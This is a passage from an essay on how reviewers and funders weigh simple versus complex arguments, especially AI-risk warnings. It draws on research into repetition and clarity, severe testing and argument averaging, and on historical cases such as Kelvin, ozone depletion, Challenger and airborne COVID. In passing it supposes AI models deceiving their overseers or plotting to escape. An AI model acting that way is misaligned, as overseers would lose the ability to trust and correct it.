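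The evidence is strongest for repetition. In a typical experiment, people see a set of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they judge a mixture of those statements and new ones, and tend to rate the repeated ones as more true. This is the *illusory truth effect*. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It found signs that studies with weak or negative results were missing from the record, and estimated the effect at g = 0.37 after correcting for this.

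The figure *g* is the gap between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen repeated statement will have a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The effect is small and varies a lot between studies. *g* was 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia, but only 0.17 for news headlines.

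Repeating a statement in different words seems to make it at least as believable as repeating it exactly, although only 16 of the 366 results tested this. A grantmaker who meets the same argument in a paper, a podcast and an application may therefore find it more believable by the third time. This gives familiar AI risks an advantage over new ones, however many steps the argument for each risk has. Short arguments may still gain more from repetition because people pass them on more often. Campaigners, for example, give politicians messages that are easy to repeat.

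Believing what one often hears is sometimes reasonable. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a mathematical model in which people become more accurate by trusting repeated statements, provided that the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. Repetition can also mean that several people have checked a claim. Suppose a careful expert is twice as likely to endorse a true argument as a false one. If five experts independently check an argument and all endorse it, the likelihood ratio is 2⁵, or 32. If one expert endorses it after checking and four others repeat the verdict, the ratio is only 2, but a listener still hears five endorsements.

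The evidence that clearer print makes statements seem truer is much weaker. Earlier experiments had found that people judged statements more true when the text contrasted more with its background. In *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2024) ran two online studies to try to replicate one of the central findings. Higher contrast did make the statements easier to read, since people read them faster, but people didn't judge them more true. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

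None of these experiments varied the number of steps in an argument. Lombrozo's work comes closer, but she varied the number of causes. Her students preferred the single-disease explanation even though both explanations were short and easy to read.

### Whether knowledge protects people

Expert reviewers know more about their subject than students know about trivia, so it matters whether knowledge overrides fluency. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, by Brashier, Fazio and colleagues, found that repetition raised belief even when people knew better. Many psychologists used to assume that knowledge would prevent this, and that nobody would come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean just by reading it twice. The paper's statistical model suggested that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge.

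*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that interpretation. Its authors refined two models, one in which people consult their knowledge first and one in which fluency can override it. Both models explained seven existing data sets about equally well. In a new experiment with 198 people, the authors added false statements so implausible that most people would reject them at once. Repetition still increased belief in these, but by less than half as much as for true statements, and only the knowledge-first model fitted the results.

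In a further, less decisive experiment, 126 students received either a useful hint or an irrelevant one before each statement. The useful hints made the students much more accurate but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model fitted better than its rival but still didn't fit well by the study's own statistical test.

Machine learning researchers are therefore probably harder to mislead with a familiar but false claim about how a particular model was trained than with a familiar forecast, because they can check the claim against what they know. Society has not yet faced superintelligent AI, so experts judging forecasts of how it will respond are closer to people guessing at unfamiliar trivia.

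### Clarity as a signal to stop

The illusory truth effect concerns how much people believe a statement. *The seductions of clarity*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, is more about when they stop thinking about it. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a quick way to judge when they have thought enough. Nguyen argues that they often go by feeling, continuing while they are confused and moving on once things feel clear.

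People can feel they understand something when they don't. According to Nguyen, the feeling comes from being able to sort cases easily, see connections and produce explanations quickly. A conspiracy theory offers all of this. When scientists, journalists and universities disagree with it, believers can explain that they belong to the plot. Its inventor can also make it as neat as they like because it doesn't have to be true. Someone who feels that everything makes sense may stop looking before they find the flaws.

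This can happen even when nobody intends to deceive. Institutions adopt numerical scores for good reasons, such as managing more information than anyone could read. Nguyen thinks these scores can also create too much clarity, as when the Human Development Index reduces the quality of life in a country to one number. A safety benchmark could likewise make a company's release decision seem too clear if a good score leads the team to stop asking what the benchmark leaves out.

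Nguyen argues that this idea fits findings from psychology, sociology and history, which makes it plausible but doesn't test it. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls for more empirical research. Part of the support comes from studies in which people more readily believed statements in a more legible font, but Aktepe and Heck's results with colour contrast are a reason to be more cautious about such findings.

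If confusion makes people keep investigating, a complicated warning should get more attention than a simple one, but this depends on how much time they have. A reviewer with a deadline can respond to confusion by rejecting the paper, and may then both accept clear arguments and drop unclear ones too early.

Nguyen discusses the philosopher J. D. Trout, who thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by their predictions and tests. Nguyen accepts that this may be right for long-term research, but doesn't think it works for everyday decisions by people with limited time. AI safety involves both. A laboratory can spend months testing an explanation of why a model misbehaves, while a grantmaker with many 300-word applications has to decide much sooner and can't test most of them.

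### From students to expert reviewers

Expert reviewers may have a weaker preference for single causes than Lombrozo's students did. She invented the diseases so that students couldn't use what they already knew, and their answers had no consequences. Reviewers know their subject, have to give reasons and often discuss a decision with others. In an earlier study by David Lagnado, which Lombrozo describes, none of the 20 computer science graduate students preferred the simple explanation when it was less probable. But Lagnado had told them the probability of each complete explanation and shown each of them several versions of the problem, so they could easily have guessed what he was testing.

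In other ways, reviewers are in a worse position. They rarely have figures for how often a complete explanation is true, and in Lombrozo's last experiment those figures largely removed the preference for simpler explanations. Her students also had every candidate explanation in front of them. Lombrozo suspects that simplicity has more influence when people have to think of explanations themselves, because they may find one sufficient cause and never consider a combination. Someone who has worked on AI safety for years has also heard its standard arguments far more often than participants in these experiments saw a statement.

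Education doesn't reliably push people towards or away from simplicity. Most of Lombrozo's students could do the maths and still chose the single disease, while the postgraduates in the study that Green and Armstrong cite rated an abstract higher when it included an irrelevant equation.

The experiments are more useful for predicting the direction of a reviewer's error than its size. Dividing a reviewer's estimate by 4 would be a mistake, because nobody has measured that factor in people who judge AI risks. Reviewers who explain an incident without knowing how common its possible causes are may lean towards a single cause. They may also overestimate how likely a detailed forecast is to come true, or how likely a familiar argument is to be correct.

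Such errors matter most when a decision is close. Doubling the odds without justification raises a probability of 50% to 67%, which could easily change a funding decision, but raises a probability of 5% only to about 10%.

### Practical corrections

Some of the following corrections have experimental support, while others rest on logic or on an untested argument.

- Compare the probabilities of complete explanations, not just of their parts. This had the largest effect in Lombrozo's experiments, where it went with a fall from 61% to 17% in the share choosing the less likely single cause. Asking people to pick the most likely explanation was much less effective. If no records exist, someone has to estimate the figures, and those estimates may contain the same preference for simplicity.

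- Write down how common each cause is before choosing between explanations. In Lombrozo's experiment with screens of aliens, about 7% had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the pair was twice as likely, people who chose the pair remembered a figure of 8% on average, while those who chose the single disease remembered 19%. Pacer and Lombrozo also found that committing to a simpler but less likely explanation distorts people's memory of what they saw earlier.

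- Rate the truth of a claim on first reading, and keep the rating. Ye and colleagues found that the illusory truth effect was only 0.10 when people judged truth at first exposure, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. The protection seems to disappear after about two days, so a reviewer who meets the claim again should look up the written rating instead of relying on memory.

- Tell reviewers exactly which claims are false. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference in the meta-analysis. Specific feedback about false statements reduced the effect or reversed it, while simply labelling them as false had no reliable effect, but these comparisons rest on very few results. Reviewers are also unlikely to correct for repetition unaided, because people tend to underestimate how much it affects their own judgments, as Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini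 (2025) note.

- Trace repeated arguments to their sources. If five reports all rely on one analysis, a funder should count it once. This follows from the arithmetic of likelihood ratios, and Ye and colleagues found some evidence that repetition has less influence when people learn that a source is unreliable.

- Estimate the short claim alongside the detailed one. A reviewer who gives "AI will cause a major financial crisis by 2030" a probability of 3%, and a particular story about how it will happen 5%, has to change at least one figure. Logic guarantees that the pair is inconsistent, but not which figure is wrong.

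- Judge prior probability and fit separately. Johnson and colleagues found that people lean in opposite directions on these two questions, so a single overall rating can hide both errors. They didn't test whether separating the questions makes people more accurate.

- Decide in advance what would end the inquiry. A panel could agree not to close a case until someone has named the argument's most doubtful assumption and one observation that would count against it. Nguyen's account suggests that this would help, because the panel would no longer be using a feeling of clarity to decide when to stop, but it has no direct experimental support.

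## Finding out what survival under criticism shows

Even after allowing for how easy an argument is to follow, people may trust it because critics have attacked it for years without finding a flaw. That record is good evidence only if the critics would probably have found a flaw had there been one.

### What a failed attack is worth

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases a theory of evidence on this condition. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) counts data as evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Mayo calls that probability *severity*. Mayo's essay *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) applies the idea to the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where workers took pressure readings to check for dangerous gas leaks. If they kept lowering the pressure until the well passed, a dangerous well might have passed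 80% of the time, so the severity would be only 0.2. Even if a safe well always passed, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety would be 1/0.8, or 1.25.

The same calculation works for arguments. Suppose that a sound argument always survives criticism, and that a good critic has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in an unsound one. Surviving one such critic has a likelihood ratio of 2. Three independent critics would all miss the flaw only one time in eight, so surviving all three has a ratio of 8. If the three had the same training and missed the same flaws, the ratio would still be about 2. A critic who only skims the abstract might have a 5% chance of finding the flaw, so surviving that critic has a ratio of about 1.05.

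Critics need the ability to find a flaw and a reason to look for one. Karl Popper held that a theory gains support only from sincere efforts to overthrow it, but Mayo points out that sincerity isn't enough. An economist could sincerely search for a bug in an AI company's training code and never find it. Able critics may have no reason to try, since few people will spend a month on an obscure warning that nobody is acting on. A reward can give them a reason, as Lifland and Kokotajlo's payment to titotal did.

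An argument can also survive criticism because its likely critics stopped reading. Suppose 100 people start reading a four-step argument, and at each step 30% of the remaining readers are unconvinced and stop. About 34 people reach the last step and 24 accept it. Most people who know the whole argument then believe it, and most readers who considered any particular step accepted it. The same would happen with an unsound argument as long as each step sounded plausible. The readers who stopped early might have found further flaws if they had kept reading.

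Refuting one rival doesn't establish a claim either. Mayo discusses an example in which someone sees a white swan. This refutes "all swans are black", so it overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over that rival. But it does little to rule out that only 30% are white. Similarly, a company that refutes a critic's claim that its model is plotting to escape hasn't shown that the model is safe, because the model could be dangerous in other ways.

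Failure to find a better theory can also be evidence for the existing one. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger argue, using string theory as an example, that when many clever scientists look for an alternative to a theory and fail, fewer serious alternatives are likely to exist, so the theory is more probable. The size of the increase depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Very few people have tried to work out how a society that runs largely on AI would behave, so the lack of a better account is weak evidence for the first one proposed.

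### Claims with nothing to attack

Some claims survive criticism because they have so little content. Dev's explanation of the electricity bill was that something must have changed since last month. That would be true whether the meter, the fridge or the weather was responsible, so its survival gives no reason to favour any of them. Similarly, "Advanced AI will have serious unintended effects on society" is almost certainly true, but a funder can't use it to choose between projects.

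Barnett and colleagues think the case for AI doom has a problem of this kind. Responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they complain that the book lacks the evidence its title promises. The title does make a specific claim, which would be false if somebody built a superintelligent AI and people survived. The claim is hard to test because nobody can safely run the experiment, but that doesn't make it empty or false. Anyone who is highly confident in it, though, needs support from something people can check.

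A claim can also lose its content gradually. An author might warn that AI trading agents will cause a market crash by 2028. After one critic objects to the date and another to the mechanism, the warning becomes "AI agents could affect market stability". The original claim has been abandoned, though the author may feel that it survived both criticisms. A judge can guard against this by keeping the first version and asking the author which observations would count against the current one.

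A warning that specifies dates and mechanisms gives critics more to attack, so it is more likely to fail, but it also deserves more credit if able critics can't fault it. Researchers who filter arguments only by whether anyone has refuted them will therefore favour vague ones.

### When weak arguments dilute strong ones

Authors can also avoid criticism by leaving out their weaker arguments, which may make them more persuasive. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, ran four experiments in which people read invented articles or posts supporting a proposal, then rated the proposal on a five-point scale. The strong argument for a new railway route was that it would cut half an hour from the journey. The weak ones were that the ride would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. The table shows the average ratings.

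| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway route | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Swimming pool renovation | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| Health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Cultural centre renovation | 3.88 | not tested | 4.22 |

The weak arguments for the railway scored 2.70 on their own and 3.47 together with the strong one. The combined score was between the two separate scores, as if readers had averaged them. In the earlier cultural centre experiment, the extra arguments were also meant to be weak, but readers rated them near the middle of the scale for strength, and support rose when they accompanied the strong argument. Obermaier and Koch suspected that this difference in strength explained the result, so they tested both kinds of argument in the health check experiment, which confirmed it.

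Each experiment had 118 to 172 participants, and the topics were unfamiliar and mattered little to them. The weak arguments always came first, so another order might give different results. Participants rated whether a proposal was good, not whether a claim was true. Experts reading about AI risk could react differently.

Some people who write about AI risk believe they have seen the same effect. Kokotajlo (2023), in *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, quotes Ronny Fernandez's claim that people judge a set of arguments by its average quality, or perhaps by its worst member unless they like the speaker. Kokotajlo thought this matched his own experience. When people asked why he expected advanced AI soon, he listed his reasons in order of importance, and often felt he would have been more persuasive if he had stopped after two. Listeners would focus on a dubious reason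 and, if he couldn't convince them of it, reject the whole set. One commenter, riceissa, hadn't noticed people averaging and suggested that they might instead respond to whatever they had most to say about.

If people do average, they will badly underestimate the risk in a disjunctive case. Five independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a total risk of about 23%, but their average is 5%. Adding a sixth route at 1% raises the total slightly but lowers the average to 4.3%, so a more complete list would make the danger seem smaller.

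Averaging makes more sense as a way to judge the speaker. A commenter on *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* explains that when someone offers several weak arguments alongside a strong one, the weak ones are a sign that the speaker can't tell the difference. The strong one is then more likely to have a flaw that the listener hasn't spotted. The commenter averages the arguments when a stranger is trying to persuade them, adds up evidence when it is independent and unfiltered, and sees no legitimate use for judging by the worst argument. Speakers who also give decent arguments against their own view are more convincing, because they probably aren't hiding other evidence.

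An author who expects readers to judge a case by the average strength of its arguments has good reason to publish only the most defensible one. Fernandez, who worried about turning concern over AI into a popular movement, said he had posted the best version of his worries and had others that were "not nearly as defensible or cool".

Suppose a researcher has one strong argument that AI models will deceive their overseers, and three moderate arguments about competition between companies, government dependence on AI and the loss of human skills. If she publishes only the first and a critic refutes it, readers may think her whole case is wrong. If nobody refutes it, funders may support only work on deception. Either way, nobody criticises the other three, so she doesn't find out which are wrong or how to improve them. The experiments suggest that she could include the moderate arguments and drop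 only any clearly weak ones. She could also say how much her conclusion depends on each argument.

### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Jonah Sinick (2013) argues in *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument* that a reader who wants to know what is true, rather than what is persuasive, may do better with several weak arguments than with one strong one. Sinick, a mathematician by training, used to look for a single strong argument on questions such as whether donors should focus on AI risk, but his views kept changing as he learned more. He noticed that new evidence more often supported the views of people who relied on many independent weak arguments.

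Likelihood ratios show why this can work. Compare three cases, starting from even odds:

- Six independent arguments with a ratio of 2 each: 2⁶ = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.
- One strong argument with a ratio of 10: 10 to 1, or about 91%.
- Six arguments that restate one source with a ratio of 2: little more than 2 to 1, or about 67%.

The last figure may be slightly above 2 because people who repeat an argument sometimes check it a little first.

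Sinick's main example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises people's earnings. He gave six arguments for it, including that graduates in these subjects earn more and that many of the best-paid jobs require quantitative skills. Each argument had a reasonable counterargument. If each counterargument independently had an even chance of succeeding, all six would succeed only about 1.5% of the time. Because some of the counterarguments overlapped, he settled on a confidence of about 90% in the claim. Even without overlap, though, 1.5% would not be the chance that the claim was false, because if five of the arguments failed, the remaining one would still be weak and the claim could easily be wrong.

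Critics replied that people can easily produce weak arguments for whichever side they favour. Suppose that 20 facts bear on a claim, and each has a two-thirds chance of supporting the claim if the claim is true and a one-third chance if it is false. Each supporting fact then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so an advocate who searches all 20 and presents six supporting facts seems to have evidence of 64 to 1. But the advocate would almost certainly find at least six if the claim were true, and would have about a 70% chance of doing so if it were false, so finding six has a likelihood ratio of only about 1/0.7, or 1.4. If the advocate had reported all 20 facts, with 13 for the claim and 7 against, the evidence would be 64 to 1 (2¹³/2⁷).

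Arguments can also depend on one another without anyone noticing. Sinick himself described an investor who likes an industry because it is growing, colleagues recommend it, its prospects look good and impressive people are joining it. A financial bubble could cause all four signs. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a quarter of bad industries are in a bubble that produces all four. The signs together can then be at most 4 times as likely in a good industry as in a bad one (1/0.25), and adding more signs that a bubble would also produce can't raise that limit.

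Sinick accepted that these were real weaknesses and recommended using both approaches together. For important questions, he suggested asking opponents for their own weak arguments. He also suggested working out four to eight independent predictions from a claim and checking whether they hold. For example, someone who suspects that AI is making institutions worse at correcting mistakes could predict that appeals against automated decisions will succeed less often and that staff will override AI recommendations less often. If they write down the predictions before checking them and report every result, they can't pick only the favourable ones.

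People who hear mostly from one side can also compare the best argument they know for each side. This prevents the larger camp from winning simply because it produces more arguments, but it ignores any real evidence in the weaker arguments.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky drew a related distinction in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, published in 2014 by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. *Sequence thinking* means building one model of the world, making a best guess at each part and accepting whatever follows. *Cluster thinking* means looking at a decision from several perspectives and weighing their conclusions, while limiting the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain.

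Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the value of each per dollar. Out of caution, they cut the space charity's figure by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and 95% again, which leaves one eight-thousandth of the original. The space charity can still come out ahead because the estimated value of colonising space is so large. A cluster thinker treats that calculation as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour, and chooses the vaccination charity because it has better evidence, more expert support and a better track record.

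Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for generating and discussing ideas, because it makes assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them, and lets people follow an argument to a conclusion that conventional wisdom would have dismissed. He thinks the world needs more of it. But he prefers cluster thinking for choosing between actions, because one missing or badly wrong number can make the conclusion of a sequence wrong. For example, the economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics to be worth buying and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If the probability of just one were really one in 100,000, his answer would be completely wrong. Karnofsky also gives the example of a drunk person considering a clever argument for jumping from a height. They would be safer distrusting any argument for such an unusual act than estimating how much drink had affected their reasoning.

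This is why Karnofsky may see no problem with an argument and still give it little weight. To change his mind, people have to make the argument less uncertain, for instance by investigating its main assumptions or reaching the same conclusion by a different method. Showing that it has no explicit flaws is not enough.

Several readers objected, including Robert Wiblin. He imagined people who believe that the solar system is all there is and give a space charity five out of five for potential impact. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, but the score can't go any higher, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often but fails hugely when the stakes are highest. Karnofsky didn't think that keeping the same decision was necessarily wrong, and he denied that cluster thinking sacrifices average results to improve typical ones.

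Helen Toner pointed out that switching to a new reason whenever someone refutes the last one looks a lot like rationalisation. Karnofsky agreed that the two are hard to tell apart. Nick Beckstead worried about doing this himself, since a person with ten arguments can easily dismiss the loss of any one. He recommended re-examining the others whenever one is seriously weakened. He also argued that a small chance of a nuclear meltdown should outweigh several much more certain considerations, such as whether an action would be rude or break company policy.

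Beckstead's example matters for warnings about AI because Karnofsky's method includes the perspective "what seems normal is good", which will count against almost any warning of an unprecedented danger. A company could reasonably refuse to shut down a product because of one long, untested argument. But if the harm would be irreversible and a precaution would require little, it shouldn't ignore the argument just because the argument is uncertain.

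### Long proofs that computers can check

In mathematics, an argument can be very complicated and still extremely hard to fault. In 1611, Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a cannonball pyramid, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with large computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years before quitting from exhaustion. The detailed claims they checked were essentially correct, and they were strongly convinced that the approach worked. But the proof had too many steps for people to check reliably, and the journal published it in full in 2006 without complete certification from the referees.

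Hales had by then started work on a *formal proof*, which *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines as one in which every logical inference has been checked back to the axioms of mathematics. A computer does the checking. Hales's team finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 years of combined work and about half a million lines of code. Most of the code runs in HOL Light, a program whose core is a few hundred lines long. Someone who trusts that core can believe each inference is valid without following the half million lines.

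The checking was severe in Mayo's sense, because a false step would almost certainly have failed. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team corrected hundreds of small errors, the most significant of which was in the hardest part of the original text. They had also changed the proof so much that they couldn't say the 1998 version was free of errors. The computer therefore verified a replacement for a proof that the referees had never certified. For one part, the team used a second program and translated its result into HOL Light by hand, which Hales calls the weakest link in the project.

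Arguments about AI risk rarely allow this kind of checking, even when it would take little computing. A computer can verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't verify by logic alone that companies will deploy a system before they understand it. Authors would also have to define terms such as "loss of control" exactly, and critics could dispute every definition. Many of the steps are only probable, so a new fact can weaken them without revealing any error in the reasoning.

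Hales's proof has a computer list every form a counterexample could take, ignoring trivial differences, and then rules them out one at a time. A deeper obstacle to doing this for AI risk is that nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could cause a disaster, or of the ways people could prevent one. An argument about AI risk can therefore be valid at every step and still leave out the consideration that matters most.

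Computers can check some parts of a safety argument. Engineers have formally verified an operating system kernel, for example, so they might also prove that the code restricting an AI system's access works as specified. They would still need other evidence that the specification covers every way the system could cause harm.

People who give complicated warnings can also borrow from how Hales's team organised its work. The team stated every assumption, broke long proofs into short ones and kept the chapters as independent as possible, so groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh could work separately. Someone who warns that AI could weaken several institutions at once could ask an economist to try to refute the claim about markets and a political scientist to try to refute the claim about governments, then publish what each examined. Readers would then know which steps had survived only because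 nobody qualified had examined them.

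## Checking the pattern against historical cases

People who think research filters turn away complicated truths often argue from history. They recall an authority with a neat theory, a critic with a messier one, and a later discovery that proved the critic right. A story like this shows that the mistake can happen, but to find out whether complexity was to blame, someone has to ask the same questions about every case, including the awkward ones:

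- What exactly did the person claim?
- In what sense was the claim complex? It might have had many assumptions, steps or causes, or just been hard to read.
- Who rejected it?
- Did they reject it because it was complex?
- What evidence settled the matter?

The reason people rejected a claim is the easiest part to get wrong, because they may have rejected a complicated one for reasons unrelated to its complexity.

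### Kelvin, Perry and the age of the Earth

In the early 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the Earth's age from how quickly its temperature rises with depth. He assumed that the planet had solidified at the same high temperature throughout and had been cooling from the outside ever since. England, Molnar and Richter (American Scientist, 2007) compare this to putting a hot roast turkey in a freezer. After 5 minutes only the outer centimetre has cooled, and the temperature rises by 20°C per millimetre of depth. After 20 minutes the cool layer is twice as thick, so the gradient is half as steep. The age is proportional to 1/gradient², so a gradient of 5°C per millimetre means that the turkey has been in the freezer for 80 minutes.

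Kelvin took an initial temperature of about 3,900°C from experiments on melting rock, and an average gradient of 36°C per kilometre from measurements underground. From these he calculated that the Earth was about 100 million years old, with a range of 24 million to 400 million. Many geologists thought the Earth was far older, and some would set no limit on its age. Kelvin also calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years, and the agreement between the two results probably made him more confident.

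The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. On Kelvin's model, a planet of that age would have a gradient of only about 5°C per kilometre. John Perry, an engineer and Kelvin's former assistant, found the error in 1894. Kelvin had assumed that the Earth was rigid and carried heat equally well at every depth. Perry suggested that heat might move much more easily in the deep interior, for example because hot rock slowly flows. The interior would then keep supplying heat to a thin solid lid, so the gradient near the surface would stay steep for much longer. With a lid 50 kilometres thick, the measured gradients fitted any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

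Perry tried to persuade Kelvin privately, then published in *Nature* in 1895. Kelvin replied in *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* that there was no reason to assume hotter rock conducts heat better. That answered one of Perry's suggestions but not the idea that the interior flows. Kelvin knew from studies of tides in the solid Earth that the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, were as rigid as steel. Perry pointed out that rock could be rigid over a day and still flow over a billion years.

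Complexity was at most part of the reason Perry failed. Biologists welcomed his conclusion while admitting that they couldn't follow the argument, and geologists took it as proof that their intuition was better than physics. But Perry also revered Kelvin and soon dropped the subject. His model was only slightly more complex than Kelvin's, dividing the Earth into two parts instead of one. England and his co-authors conclude that Kelvin's mistake was to use "the wrong simple physics". They add that geologists' estimates of the Earth's age were as wrong as Kelvin's, and often more so. Someone who sided with the geologists because the Earth is complicated would have been right to doubt Kelvin's figure, but would have had no reliable one to replace it.

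### Ozone and the missing clouds

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Their argument was short. CFCs survive until they reach the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys ozone and emerges unchanged, so it can destroy more. In 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs as spray-can propellants.

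Official forecasts of the eventual loss then rose and fell. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated 7.5% in 1976, and another raised this to 16.5%, according to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980). Later reports cut the figure to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in early 1984. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered*, published that March, suggested that the United States had acted "more out of fear than foresight". Pielke writes in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* that people who wanted to slow further regulation cited the falling estimates.

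In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues (1986) reported in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* that October ozone at Halley Bay was about 30% lower in 1980–84 than in 1957–73. The loss surprised even Molina, who recalled in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that he and Rowland had made only a general prediction about the ozone layer and hadn't expected a large effect in the coldest place on Earth.

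The forecasts had relied on reactions between gases. In those reactions chlorine does the most damage about 40 kilometres up, but most ozone lies between 10 and 30 kilometres. Lower down, most of the chlorine is locked up in two gases that don't attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. Solomon and her co-authors proposed that the two react on the surfaces of the thin clouds that form in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere:

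HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

When the Sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms that destroy ozone. The reaction also turns nitrogen into nitric acid (HNO₃), which leaves less nitrogen dioxide to bind the chlorine again. The damage needs both cold and sunlight, so it comes in spring.

In 1987 scientists found about a hundred times as much chlorine monoxide over Antarctica as gas reactions alone could explain (Solomon, 1999, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*). Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine attacks ozone. The 1986 proposal had still got some of the chemistry wrong. It emphasized a sequence of ozone-destroying reactions that was too slow to cause the observed loss so early in spring. Researchers later found that a different sequence caused about 75% of the loss.

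This case is weaker evidence of a bias against complexity than it first appears. The forecasters' models left out an important process even though they already included 150 or more reactions among about 50 substances. Rowland had suggested by 1984 that the two gases react quickly on surfaces, but Solomon describes a gap in scientists' understanding, not a decision to reject the idea as too complicated. Later measurements also found roughly the predicted 10% loss at 40 kilometres, where the gas reactions applied. The short argument of 1974 had already persuaded the United States to act, while later, more detailed forecasts made the danger look smaller.

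The forecasters had good reason to be cautious about their own figures. The Academy's 1982 report warned that the models might omit important substances and that there could be surprises. This warning was the most useful part of the report, and a policymaker who quoted only the falling percentages would have missed it.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in each booster. Hot gas had leaked past the main seals on the coldest launch so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). The forecast for the morning was about 26°F (−3°C).

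The engineers' argument had several steps. Cold hardens the rubber, so the main ring takes longer to fill the gap. If gas gets past it, the joint depends on a backup ring, which by then may be unable to seal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said using a cold ring was like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had been unable to quantify his concern because he had no data. According to his account at the Online Ethics Center, NASA had asked him for numbers several times.

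Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked far more, leaving jet-black grease along a 110-degree arc of one joint. Jerry Mason, a Thiokol executive, testified that in tests a ring had still sealed with large pieces cut out of it. The warm-weather leak and the ring tests counted against the engineers' case, but neither showed that the joint would work at 26°F.

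Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, told the Commission that his team had always had to show that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". They couldn't prove it, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

Nobody seems to have dismissed the warning because it had too many steps. Mason accepted that a cold ring might move more slowly. The dispute was about how much evidence the engineers needed and who had to provide it. If the chance of disaster had been 10%, the engineers could never have proved that the booster would fail, but the risk of killing the crew would easily have justified waiting for warmer weather. Missing information mattered too. The Commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch didn't know about the engineers'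 objections, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

This is therefore a reason not to demand precise proof, whether an argument is simple or complex. OpenAI's rule that a dangerous capability must be measurable before the company tracks it most closely could create a similar problem. An employee with a well-founded worry but no test for it would be in much the same position as Boisjoly.

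### Droplets and airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that COVID-19 was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called claims that it was misinformation. It held that the virus spread mainly by touch and in large droplets that fall to the ground close to an infected person. Many scientists thought people were also inhaling it in aerosols, particles so small that some float for hours. WHO acknowledged the importance of aerosols on 30 April 2021, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) followed a week later. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the delay and argue that it led to too much surface cleaning and too little attention to masks and ventilation.

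Experts were slow to accept that many diseases spread through the air, and part of the reason may go back to 1910. For most of history, people had blamed disease on miasma, or bad air. Charles Chapin, an American public health official, wanted to turn attention to contact and droplets, and he argued that spread through the air was very unlikely. His view became the standard one. In 1962 researchers demonstrated that tuberculosis spreads through the air, but experts still accepted only a few diseases as airborne, chiefly those that clearly infected people in other rooms.

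That standard was too demanding. Aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are usually thickest near the person who breathes them out. Droplets and aerosols can therefore both explain a pattern of mostly close-range infections, so observing that pattern has a likelihood ratio near 1. Health officials who treated it as evidence for droplets, the established theory, were mistaken.

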